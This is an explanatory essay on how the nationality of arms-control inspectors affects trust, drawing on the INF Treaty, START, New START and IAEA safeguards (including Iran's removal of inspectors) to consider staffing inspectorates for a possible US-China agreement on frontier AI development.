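# Staffing multinational AI inspectorates with nationals of rival states

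## Why the nationality of an inspector matters

Many arms control agreements depend on an inspectorate, a body of people who check on site whether states keep their promises. Inspectors have been posted at missile factories and have toured nuclear plants. If the United States and China agreed to limit or monitor AI development, inspectors would have to visit frontier AI developers, the companies and state laboratories that build the most capable AI models. An inspector's nationality could affect whether both governments believed a report on a developer in California or Hangzhou.

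The question is still hypothetical. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the US and China agreed in September on talks about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for handling incidents. They later agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that mutually acceptable ways of checking such commitments still need research and testing.

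### Espionage and partiality

A government may fear espionage, in which an inspector carries secrets home, or partiality, in which an inspector hides or invents a violation to suit a government. Either can happen without the other, since an inspector can write an honest report and still pass on a memorised trade secret, or learn nothing of value and still lie about what was in the building.

Suppose an inspection takes place in Hangzhou. The Chinese government would worry that an American inspector might copy a technique or report a breach that never happened. It would be comfortable with a Chinese inspector, but the US government would then doubt any clean report. If the inspection took place in California, the two governments' concerns would be reversed.

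Using third-country nationals, who are citizens of neither rival, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes two reasons a state may distrust a neutral monitor. The state may suspect that the monitor would withhold evidence of cheating, or that its adversary has infiltrated the monitoring body, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

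### Three ways to staff an inspectorate

In party-on-party inspection, each state sends its own nationals to check the other. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Each government trusts its own nationals, so it is less worried about bias than it would be with inspectors from elsewhere. But each must also let in its rival's nationals, and other countries have little reason to believe those inspectors when they allege a breach.

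In treaty-body inspection, an international organisation carries out the inspections, and its staff answer to it rather than to a government. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, created by the Chemical Weapons Convention, works this way. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Leklem and Maheshwari, lists two advantages of such a body. When a treaty has many member states, they do not have to organise visits to one another, and states find it harder to dismiss the body's findings as politically motivated. The drawback is that both rivals have to trust staff whom neither controls.

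States can also borrow inspectors from an existing body. The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. Borrowing saves years of recruitment, but the new agreement also takes on the existing staff's mix of nationalities and whatever quarrels member states already have with that staff.

### The international civil servant

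International organisations rely on international civil servants, employees who may take no instructions from any government. The classic statement of the idea is in the *UN Charter* of 1945. Under Article 100, UN employees from the Secretary-General down may not "seek or receive instructions from any government" or from anyone else outside the organisation. Member states also promise to respect the international character of the staff's work and not to try to influence it. A government that pressures one of its citizens in the secretariat therefore breaks the Charter, as does a citizen who complies.

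Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints staff according to regulations set by the General Assembly. The "paramount consideration" is to secure the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity, but recruiters must also give "due regard" to hiring on as wide a geographical basis as possible. If the best candidates come from a handful of countries, the article supports hiring them, but it also gives the countries left out good grounds to complain.

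Nationality matters more in an inspectorate than in most offices, because states judge an inspectorate's findings partly by who made them. Even superb engineers would not persuade one rival if they all came from the other's allies. The people best able to judge an AI laboratory's work are also hard to recruit, because laboratories want to hire them too. Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on frontier AI at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million.

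### Vetting, acceptance and confinement

Article 100 is a rule of conduct, and a suspicious government will want more than that. It can vet the inspector, insist on a right to accept or refuse them, or limit what they can learn. These safeguards work quite differently, though people often group them together as matters of trust.

Vetting means checking someone's background, loyalties and exposure to pressure before giving them access to secrets. Who does the checking affects whether other states trust the result. Beijing, for example, may distrust a candidate because American security officials cleared them.

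Acceptance is the inspected state's agreement to a named inspector. Designation formally entitles that person to inspect there. An objection is the state's refusal of an inspector, before or after designation. A state can object to an inspector who passed every background check or accept one whom nobody has vetted. The right to object helps a state protect its secrets, but it also lets a cheating state keep out the inspectors most likely to catch it.

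Confinement applies to inspectors of any nationality. Officials of the inspected state escort them throughout the visit. Managed-access rules let inspectors check what they came for while other secrets stay covered or out of reach. Instruments can also help. Coe and Vaynman relate that, for the INF Treaty, the American side devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. None of these measures stops an inspector from lying, and confinement that is too tight will hide violations along with the secrets.

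### Who has inspected whom

Rival states have mostly used their own people to check each other's compliance with arms control agreements. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used data from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden to count 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral agreements, the parties checked each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, they did so under 53 percent of the 38 mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty handled 26 percent and an existing outside body handled 21 percent.

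Challenge inspections take place because one state accuses another of a breach. Institutional bodies conduct them in 9 of the 13 cases in the data, although these bodies account for only 21 percent of all mechanisms. On these figures, roughly four in ten institutional mechanisms involve challenge inspections, compared with about one in twenty of those in which the parties inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries.

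That may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. The counts come from a two-day online event in April 2026, where more than 20 teams worked with the Alva Myrdal Centre's datasets, according to the centre's *AMC Data*. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements. Leklem and Maheshwari, who used the same 99 mechanisms at the same event, count 33, and neither team explains the difference. This discrepancy does not affect the percentages, since both teams calculate them from mechanisms rather than agreements.

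Nobody can infer a cause from these numbers. Multilateral treaties may use international staff because a hundred states cannot easily organise visits to one another. If challenge provisions are mainly in multilateral treaties, international staff will handle most of the challenges whether or not anyone finds them more credible. Thirteen cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. Among bilateral treaties, a few American-Soviet and American-Russian ones contain many mechanisms each, which can make the practice of one pair of states look like a general rule.

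Political circumstances may explain both the treaty and its staffing. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from the same database for the intensity of their verification, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 1991 START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons scored highest, at 58.69, and the INF Treaty scored 53.74. Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand rigorous checks of each other. If so, party-on-party inspection was acceptable to two well-matched rivals, and its frequency is weak evidence of whether it would suit a less even pair.

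The counts also describe treaty texts, which can differ considerably from practice. Leklem and Maheshwari observe that states have tended not to invoke challenge inspections against suspected violators with a great-power patron. The sample is also selective. An analysis by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, so about three in four have no mechanism in the count. Agreements that rivals wanted but failed to reach are missing.

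### Why access that reassures also exposes

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons when arming costs both sides so much. They argue that the obstacle is inspection. A state could dispel its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival inspect its bases, but an inspector who can see that a base holds no forbidden weapons can also see how to attack it.

They set this out in a model with two states. State B may arm in secret, and state A watches. An attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ in any one period. A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B admits inspectors. B has no reason to cheat covertly as long as

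δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the agreement saves the two states compared with its collapse, G is what B gains by becoming armed compared with being caught and punished, and δ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The left side is the chance that the cheating comes to light, because it succeeds or because A detects it, multiplied by the most that B could then lose. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. B will therefore cheat if monitoring falls below a minimum level, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

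There is also a maximum level of access, set by the security requirement. As access grows, A learns more about B's weaknesses and would do better in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point A would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the agreement, and B, foreseeing this, refuses to allow that much access. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, there would be no maximum, and a deal would always be possible even with imperfect monitoring.

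The fears about inspectors' nationality fit Coe and Vaynman's framework closely, although Coe and Vaynman did not model the choice of inspectors. An inspector who shields the inspected state makes the transparency requirement harder to meet, because violations are less likely to be detected. One who spies for the rival increases what the rival gains from each visit, which threatens the security requirement. An inspector who invents violations is harder to fit in, because the model has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman do note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, since a state might comply and still be punished.

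Between the world wars, Britain opposed arms inspections that would have exposed its military weakness rather than any violation. The great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could hardly miss it, but limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", tolerable only while other countries did not know. France, whose security Britain had guaranteed, was among the countries Britain least wanted to find out. A neutral inspector would have reassured Britain only if the inspector reported on compliance and disclosed nothing else.

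Cases like this are strong evidence that governments worried about exposure. It is less clear how often that worry was decisive, because Coe and Vaynman examine three settings, chosen for their variety.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the argument to AI by imagining an American-Chinese agreement under which each country must declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A training run is the long computation that produces a new model. To check whether a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips the laboratory has, how they connect, how heavily it uses them and what it runs on them. The same facts could reveal how the laboratory organises its most valuable process and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. In Daley's view, "trust the inspector" does not solve this problem.

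The risk of an inspector leaking sensitive information depends on what the inspector comes to do. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect little leakage from a person who walks through a data centre, because the visit is meant to show the layout, hardware and cables. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that someone in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A walk-through is therefore fairly safe but nearly useless for finding out what the chips have been computing. To find that out, somebody may have to examine code, data or the models themselves. Harack and colleagues call a person who judges compliance from such information an assessor. An assessor's nationality would matter much more than that of an inspector who only counts chips.

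Cryptography might replace part of the inspector's work. An article in Lawfare describes techniques by which one country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine, without revealing anything but the result. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the most sensitive computations would first require serious investment in data centre security. Even then, Harack and colleagues would send human inspectors to confirm that the hardware complies with the agreement.

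## American and Russian inspectors under the INF Treaty and New START

The inspectors whom the United States and the Soviet Union sent each other from 1988 did not claim to be independent. The first Americans were mainly military officers, linguists and missile specialists who worked for the Defense Department's new On-Site Inspection Agency. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the agency's official 1993 history, its first director was Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, a former army attaché in the Soviet Union. Attachés are embassy officers who openly gather information about the host country's forces.

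In August 1988 Lajoie took a team to the Soviet test range at Kapustin Yar to watch the destruction of a missile. When it began to rain, several inspectors sheltered inside the missile's canister. Lajoie remarks in *The INF Treaty* that four years earlier an attaché who came within a hundred miles of the place would have been in serious trouble. The American inspectors still represented a rival state, but the two governments had agreed where they could go, what they could bring and how long they could stay.

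### At the factory gate

The INF Treaty covered missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Most inspections under it were short visits by teams of up to ten. The treaty also let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one factory in the other's country, around the clock, for at least 3 years and at most 13.

The resident American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. The missile plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to Lajoie, the second stages of the two missiles were within six inches of being identical, and the Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister. The inspectors had no right to enter the plant, but they patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter and measured the railcars that came out. Eight times a year they could pick a missile and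 look inside its opened canister.

The United States had no factory that raised the same problem, but nearly every right in the treaty was mutual. Soviet inspectors therefore went to Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until 1987. They watched the vehicles leaving the plant and measured any cargo large enough to be the first stage of a Pershing II. Both sides would lose the right to keep resident inspectors if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled a banned type.

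Most of the Americans at Votkinsk were contractors rather than government employees. Harahan reports that the Hughes Technical Services Company supplied up to 23 of the 30, including engineers, technicians, linguists and cooks, and that a few officers commanded them.

The residents lived under tight restrictions. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who arrived in 1991, described 30 people confined to about two and a half acres. They had to ask 24 hours ahead for permission to leave, often did not get it, and always went out with escorts. In Utah, Soviet inspectors gave talks to local clubs and went to sports events under escort, but could not visit private homes.

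Lifflander (2012), in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, counts at least half a dozen marriages that grew out of relationships at Votkinsk, where most of the Americans were men and the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired young women as linguists. Security services usually regard such relationships as a possible source of pressure on staff.

The worst quarrel at the two factories was over CargoScan, the system the treaty allowed the Americans to use at Votkinsk to X-ray railcars and measure the second stage of the missile inside. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of the magnetic tapes, the operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. In March they took three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk.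 After five days of talks they agreed on changes, and the scanner was running by the end of the month.

Harahan treats this dispute as the only major way the system departed from its negotiators' plans. As an official historian, he may be inclined to view the agency's record favorably. Still, the Soviets in this case objected to the equipment and its use, not to the nationality or conduct of the people operating it.

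### From nomination to departure

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. It had no resident inspectors, but each side could make up to 18 visits a year.

The official American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains how the United States could send a missile specialist to inspect a Russian submarine base. The specialist had to be an American citizen and be on a list of at most 300 inspectors. The two governments exchanged their first lists within 25 days of the treaty's entry into force, and each then had 30 days to provide visas. After that, a government could update its list once every 45 days, with up to 30 names each time.

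American inspectors traveled to Russia under New START in teams of no more than ten. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required at least two members to speak Russian, and everyone wore civilian clothes. Russia received at least 32 hours' notice of an inspection, but the team leader had up to four hours after landing to name the base. The Russians then had 24 hours to get the team there.

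Russian escorts met the team at the airport and examined its equipment in front of the inspectors. The escorts normally had to accept a model on the agreed list, but they could challenge a device if they thought someone had altered it for another purpose.

The escorts decided how the inspectors travelled. At the base, inspectors could communicate with local staff only through the escorts, and they contacted the American embassy on equipment that the Russians provided. They could divide into smaller groups, but nobody could go off alone. Only the Russians could take photographs, which they did at the inspectors' request. If a question about an object or building was unresolved, the Russians had to photograph that object or building, and each side kept a copy of the photograph with its report.

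Even within these limits, the inspectors could choose a missile at a submarine base, count the warheads on it, and compare the number with Russia's declaration. If the Russians said an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

If an escort thought an inspector had broken the rules, the escort could tell the team leader, who had to prevent it from happening again. An unresolved complaint could go into the inspection report, along with the leader's reply. Inspectors could complain about escorts in the same way.

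The team had to leave Russia within 24 hours of returning to the airport. Inspectors could not publish what they had learned without the consent of both governments, even after they left the job.

The Russians also had some protection against invented violations, because officials from both sides certified the measurements. Other countries could see only what both governments agreed to release.

### Grounds for refusing an inspector

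A government could reject a New START inspector only for one of a few specified reasons, and dislike or distrust of the person alone was not enough. START I, which New START replaced, had a similar rule in its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The two rules differed mainly on earlier misconduct and on the resident monitors whom START I allowed at missile factories.

| | START I | New START |
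|---|---|---|
| Maximum list | 400 visiting inspectors and 300 residents | 300 visiting inspectors |
| Grounds for refusing a visiting inspector | Indictment in the inspected state, a criminal conviction, or expulsion by that state | The same, plus earlier removal from the list for breaking inspection rules |
| Grounds for refusing a resident | The inspected state finds the person unacceptable | No residents |
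| Grounds for refusing aircrew | The inspected state finds the person unacceptable | The same |

Under both treaties, the inspected state could also demand the removal of an inspector it had already accepted if it found that the person had broken the inspection rules or met one of the criminal or expulsion grounds. New START's extra ground for objection closed a small gap in START I, which let a government have an inspector removed for breaking the rules but did not let it cite that breach to object if the other side proposed the same person again.

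Suspected work for an intelligence service was not on either list, so a former attaché such as Lajoie could qualify as long as the host had never expelled him. Neither treaty gave the host a right to vet the other side's candidates in depth. START I required only a name, date and place of birth, and a passport number if available.

The INF Treaty had also allowed a host to reject a proposed resident simply as unacceptable. The host probably had this wider power because residents stayed beside a sensitive plant for weeks or months and had more time to make contacts than visiting inspectors, who spent only a day or so at most sites.

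The host could refuse inspectors only on narrow grounds, but it could create some of those grounds itself by indicting someone or expelling a diplomat who might later become an inspector. It also decided for itself whether an inspector had broken the rules, and if it found a violation, New START required the other side to recall the inspector promptly. A government acting in bad faith could have applied these grounds very broadly.

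### Why a closed list could work

A government that invented reasons to refuse inspectors could expect its own inspectors to be refused in return. If Moscow indicted American inspectors on flimsy charges, Washington could do the same to Russians, and both would lose access they valued. This threat could work without a court deciding who was right.

The closed list of reasons for rejecting inspectors made abuse easier to recognise. If a treaty lets a government reject anyone it finds unacceptable, the other side cannot easily tell a real security concern from an attempt to obstruct inspections. A run of rejections is much harder to justify when the treaty permits only a few, fairly concrete reasons.

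Rejecting one person also achieved little. The other side had 300 names to choose from for teams of ten, so it could send somebody else. It could also propose 30 new names every 45 days, or about 240 a year. A government trying to stop inspections by rejecting inspectors would have had to reject so many that its purpose would be obvious.

At Votkinsk and Magna, officials constantly compared how each side treated the other's staff. Harahan reports that Soviet officials kept raising the treatment of their inspectors in Utah, so the first American commanders at Votkinsk often flew there to learn about problems when they were back in the United States. The On-Site Inspection Agency both sent American inspectors abroad and escorted Soviet inspectors at American sites. Lajoie welcomed having "both sides of the coin" because reciprocity was such a large part of the treaty.

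Although the two sides had equal inspection rights, the Americans had carried out 245 inspection missions by mid-1989 and the Soviets 97, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. The Soviet Union had many more sites subject to inspection, which probably explains much of the gap. The Soviets may also have had less need for inspections. Before inspections began, a senior Pentagon official told the same newspaper, in *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door*, that the Soviets could keep track of American compliance by sending a reporter to congressional hearings.

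If the official was right, Moscow had less to lose than Washington from an end to inspections. Reciprocity restrains a government only while it wants to keep its own access. A government that can get the information elsewhere, or no longer expects to use its inspection rights, has less reason to restrain itself.

### Precautions against spying

Both governments expected some spying. One American official told the Los Angeles Times that "we'll try to see what we shouldn't see" and that the Soviets would do the same. The newspaper's *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance* reported that American inspectors would gather military and industrial intelligence as well as check the missiles. American escorts would watch for Soviet espionage.

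The FBI director selected the On-Site Inspection Agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. Staff at the Hercules plant in Utah received security training before the Soviet inspectors arrived. Customs officers routinely searched the luggage of Soviet inspectors entering the United States.

During the first week of inspections, Soviet staff covered instruments in launch control centres with butcher paper, and Americans put tarpaulins over computer consoles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors*. American officials also worried that a Soviet inspector living in Utah might build a listening device with parts from a local electronics shop.

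The preparations later became a permanent programme. The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) assigned the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had taken over the inspection agency's work, to help sites prepare. The agency's teams could advise military bases and private defence contractors. The National Security Agency helped with information security, and the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied intelligence analysis and staff.

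Governments also had to consider what their own inspectors might have revealed or learned abroad. Lajoie's agency briefed its teams on their way into the Soviet Union and debriefed them on their way out, at air bases in Germany and Japan. *DTRA posts RFP for security and counterintelligence operations support services*, an Intelligence Community News article about a contract notice, lists counterintelligence briefings, debriefings and escorts among the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's programmes.

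The newspaper reports from the INF period describe fears and precautions, but they do not identify any inspector whom either side caught spying. A Soviet defector said that Soviet officials had visited American aircraft plants with adhesive on their shoes to pick up metal filings, but those visits took place before the INF inspections.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that little spying took place. The Los Angeles Times noted that both governments had a political reason to stay quiet, because a spying scandal would have helped domestic opponents of arms control. A host would also have had difficulty prosecuting an offender, because START I gave inspectors diplomatic immunity that only their own government could waive. Quietly removing the inspector would usually have been simpler. The two governments may also have tolerated some intelligence gathering because each expected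 to benefit from it.

### How the inspections stopped

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in August 2022, about six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia turned the American team back. Russia complained that the United States was demanding access to Russian sites while denying Russian inspectors access to American ones (ScheerPost, 2022). Russia said Western sanctions, including restrictions on visas and flights, kept its inspectors from travelling. The United States denied that its measures prevented Russian inspections.

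Russia invoked a clause that allowed a government to exempt facilities from inspection temporarily in exceptional circumstances, rather than using the procedure for objecting to individual inspectors. The American analysis of the treaty gives examples such as an air base supporting a military operation or a site damaged by a natural disaster, and it records an understanding that exemptions should be infrequent. Russia applied the clause to all its facilities that were open to inspection.

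In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, linking the decision to Western support for Ukraine. The United States responded in June with countermeasures that included revoking the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew. The closed list had protected individual inspectors from arbitrary refusal, but it could not prevent a government from barring all of them at once.

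New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but this would not have restored inspections.

Staffing contributed to the dispute because each side used its own citizens as inspectors, which made inspections depend on visas and flights between two countries whose relations were collapsing. Inspectors from a third country might have avoided some of the travel restrictions Russia complained about.

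A different choice of inspectors probably would not have saved the inspections. Russia's exemption closed its facilities to inspectors of any nationality, and Russia later suspended the whole treaty. The reasons it gave in 2023 concerned the war and relations with the West, not the honesty or conduct of American inspectors. In 1990, by contrast, both governments still wanted inspections to continue, and they settled the dispute over the X-ray scanner within weeks.

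## The International Atomic Energy Agency and inspectors a state will not admit

A state that accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can normally refuse any inspector, before or after they start work, without giving a reason. New START allowed refusals only on a short list of grounds, and each side knew that if it refused an inspector, the other could retaliate against the inspectors it sent. The IAEA lacks this leverage because its inspectors work for the agency. A government that refuses them has no inspectors of its own abroad who could face retaliation, unless it has a separate arrangement like the one under which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other.

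IAEA inspectors check that countries have not diverted nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons, work the agency calls safeguards. They measure the material, check seals and cameras, take samples and compare the results with each country's accounts.

### Recruitment and secrecy

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute has staffing rules similar to the UN Charter's on merit, geographical spread and independence from governments, but adds that recruiters should consider how much each member contributes to the agency. There are no fixed quotas, but a large contributor has a better claim to posts than a small one.

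Article VII forbids governments to instruct inspectors, but governments can withhold the contributions that pay inspectors' salaries, which also gives them some power over the staff as a whole. In June 2026 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told its board that members owed €250 million and that without the money the agency could not meet its payroll after mid-August. Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026) quotes Matthew Sharp, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT, who thought the United States was probably a main cause of the shortfall. In March the State Department had pressed the agency to re-examine what it paid inspectors and other staff.

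The Statute also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information that they learn at work. Under rules from the 1960s, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), an inspector could share a secret only with the Director General and colleagues whom the Director General had authorised to know it for their safeguards work.

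Most countries without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement based on INFCIRC/153, a model that the IAEA published in 1972. The agreement binds the agency as well as its staff. The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except that it may give specific information to its 35-country Board of Governors as far as the agency's work requires. A rival with a seat on the Board can therefore lawfully learn about an inspected state's plants without any inspector leaking anything.

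INFCIRC/153 also limits the agency to requesting the minimum information it needs. A state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors come to read them.

The designation rules in INFCIRC/153 do not require a background check on an inspector. The inspected state receives the candidate's name, qualifications, nationality, grade and any other relevant particulars. Its security services can investigate further, and the state can refuse the candidate if they find something they dislike.

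### From proposal to refusal

Suppose the agency wants to send an Argentine specialist in uranium enrichment to inspect plants in Japan. The machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The Director General writes to the Japanese government with the specialist's details, and Japan has 30 days to reply. If it accepts, the Director General may designate the specialist, and Japan must provide any visa needed as quickly as possible.

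Most governments do not reply when the IAEA proposes an inspector. In a guide for national authorities, the IAEA (2014) says it treats silence as acceptance. It advises states to accept the people it proposes because a larger pool of designated inspectors makes visits easier to plan.

If Japan objects to a proposed inspector, the IAEA has to propose someone else. Japan can also object at any time after designation. Before most routine inspections, the agency must give Japan notice that names the inspectors. It must do so at least 24 hours ahead for plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and at least a week ahead for most others. Japanese officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay or obstruct them.

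The agency's remedy is weak. If a state's repeated refusal of inspectors would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". INFCIRC/153 does not specify how many refusals are too many or what action the Board should take. It also provides for arbitration of disputes, but arbitrators would have little to decide when a state needs no reason to object. The Board can take the stronger step of reporting a state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, but refusing one inspector, or even several, would rarely justify that.

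Under the model, if the state and the agency cannot complete the designations in the first 30 days of an agreement, the agency can use temporarily designated inspectors for the first visits.

### Exclusion by nationality

A state needs no reason to object to an inspector, so it can select inspectors by nationality. Roger Richter, an American who had worked as an IAEA inspector, told US senators in 1981 that the inspectors Iraq admitted came from the Soviet bloc. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme.

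The earlier inspectors may not have had much chance of finding the programme, because INFCIRC/153 let routine inspectors visit only agreed points in plants that the state had declared. Americans working under the same rules might have missed just as much, so the inspectors' nationality may not explain the failure.

Iran has a longer record of refusing inspectors. In January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme, Iran barred 38 of them. The agency said it still had enough designated inspectors to do its work. The timing suggests that Iran was responding to the Security Council and that the inspectors' conduct had little to do with the decision.

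In its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran agreed to raise the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150, and generally to allow inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. The United States, which has had no diplomatic relations with Iran since 1980, therefore accepted a deal under which its own nationals were unlikely to carry out inspections.

The clause gave the agency a minimum number of inspectors and a presumption in favour of most nationalities, neither of which INFCIRC/153 provides. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether in February 2021, after the United States withdrew in 2018. In September 2025 the agency still had 122 inspectors designated for Iran.

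### The American rules

The United States has its own exclusions. Like China, it is one of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The treaty does not oblige these five to accept inspections, but China and the United States have both volunteered some civilian plants. The United States has also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information.

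In *22 USC 8162*, reproduced by OpenJurist, Congress barred nationals of any country that the State Department lists as a supporter of terrorism from entering the United States to carry out inspections under the protocol or a related agreement. The department added Iran to that list in 1984. The statute also requires American officials to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times. To protect information of direct national security significance, the president must ensure that every site open to inspection under the protocol is assessed for vulnerability and counterintelligence risks at least every five years.

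The nationality rule applies no matter how qualified or trustworthy the inspector is. An Iranian physicist who had worked in Vienna for 20 years and opposed the government in Tehran could not inspect an American reactor. A fixed rule does help the agency, because it knows in advance whom it cannot send. The United States cannot use the rule to remove an effective inspector halfway through an investigation unless it first adds that inspector's country to the list.

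China is not on the list, so the statute does not bar Chinese inspectors, although Washington could still object to them individually. The requirement for escorts and site assessments applies to inspectors of every nationality, so Congress apparently did not expect that excluding a few nationalities would keep American secrets safe.

### The inspectors Iran removed in 2023

In September 2023 Iran withdrew the designation of several inspectors who checked its enrichment plants. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said they were among its most experienced experts and had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors designated for the country.

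Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, admitted that the safeguards agreement formally permitted Iran to bar the inspectors, but he called the decision "disproportionate and unprecedented" and said it directly and severely affected the agency's ability to inspect. Iran had barred 38 people in 2007, so the number alone can hardly have been unprecedented. Grossi seems to have objected to the loss of the inspectors' expertise.

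Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, replied that Britain, France, Germany and the United States had abused the Board for political purposes, and that Iran had warned of the consequences. The four countries had just led a statement at the Board accusing Iran of failing to meet its safeguards commitments. In the remarks that Nuclear Engineering International quotes, Kanaani did not accuse the inspectors of spying or any other misconduct.

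The removal looks like retaliation, but INFCIRC/153 gave the agency no way to contest it on that ground. Iran could remove the agency's best inspectors because it was angry with other governments, say so openly, and still be within its rights. New START's closed list would not have allowed this.

### The Fordow papers

Two years later Iran had a more specific complaint. Two inspectors who visited Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, on 14 May 2025 took some pages of a document describing the plant's design to Vienna, when they should have returned them to the agency's working area at the site. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the pages contained some description of the plant's interior but nothing that compromised its security. The agency returned them on 26 May and wrote to Iran the next day to express regret.

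Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States bombed Fordow and other sites on 22 June. On 14 August, 11 weeks after the agency's letter, Iran accused the two inspectors of breaching the safeguards agreement and objected to their continued designation. The IAEA called the decision unjustified because the incident had involved no breach of confidentiality.

Outsiders cannot check the agency's description of the pages. Nothing in its account suggests that the pages reached another government, and the agency itself told Iran about the mistake. Still, a description of the plant's interior had left Iran less than six weeks before American aircraft bombed the plant. Most governments would have been suspicious, and many would have asked for different inspectors.

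A right to object freely is most defensible in a case like this. Iran could remove two people without proving that they were spies or revealing what its own security services knew. But the agency lost two experienced inspectors over what may have been a clerical error.

### Accusations of spying

Iranian politicians have for years accused inspectors of spying. In 2012 the lawmaker Evaz Heidarpour said Iran would not let "Western spies" inspect the Parchin military complex, according to JTA's *Iran accuses IAEA of demanding Parchin visit to spy* (2012). The accusations became more frequent and more personal after the attacks of June 2025.

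In July 2025 a senior Iranian member of parliament alleged that inspectors had hidden surveillance microchips in their shoes, according to Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025). Iran International reported that Kayhan, a newspaper affiliated with the Supreme Leader, repeated the allegation and wrote that the agency was acting as the eyes of America and Israel. An aide to the speaker of parliament said that Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, according to *Aide to Iranian parliament chief*.

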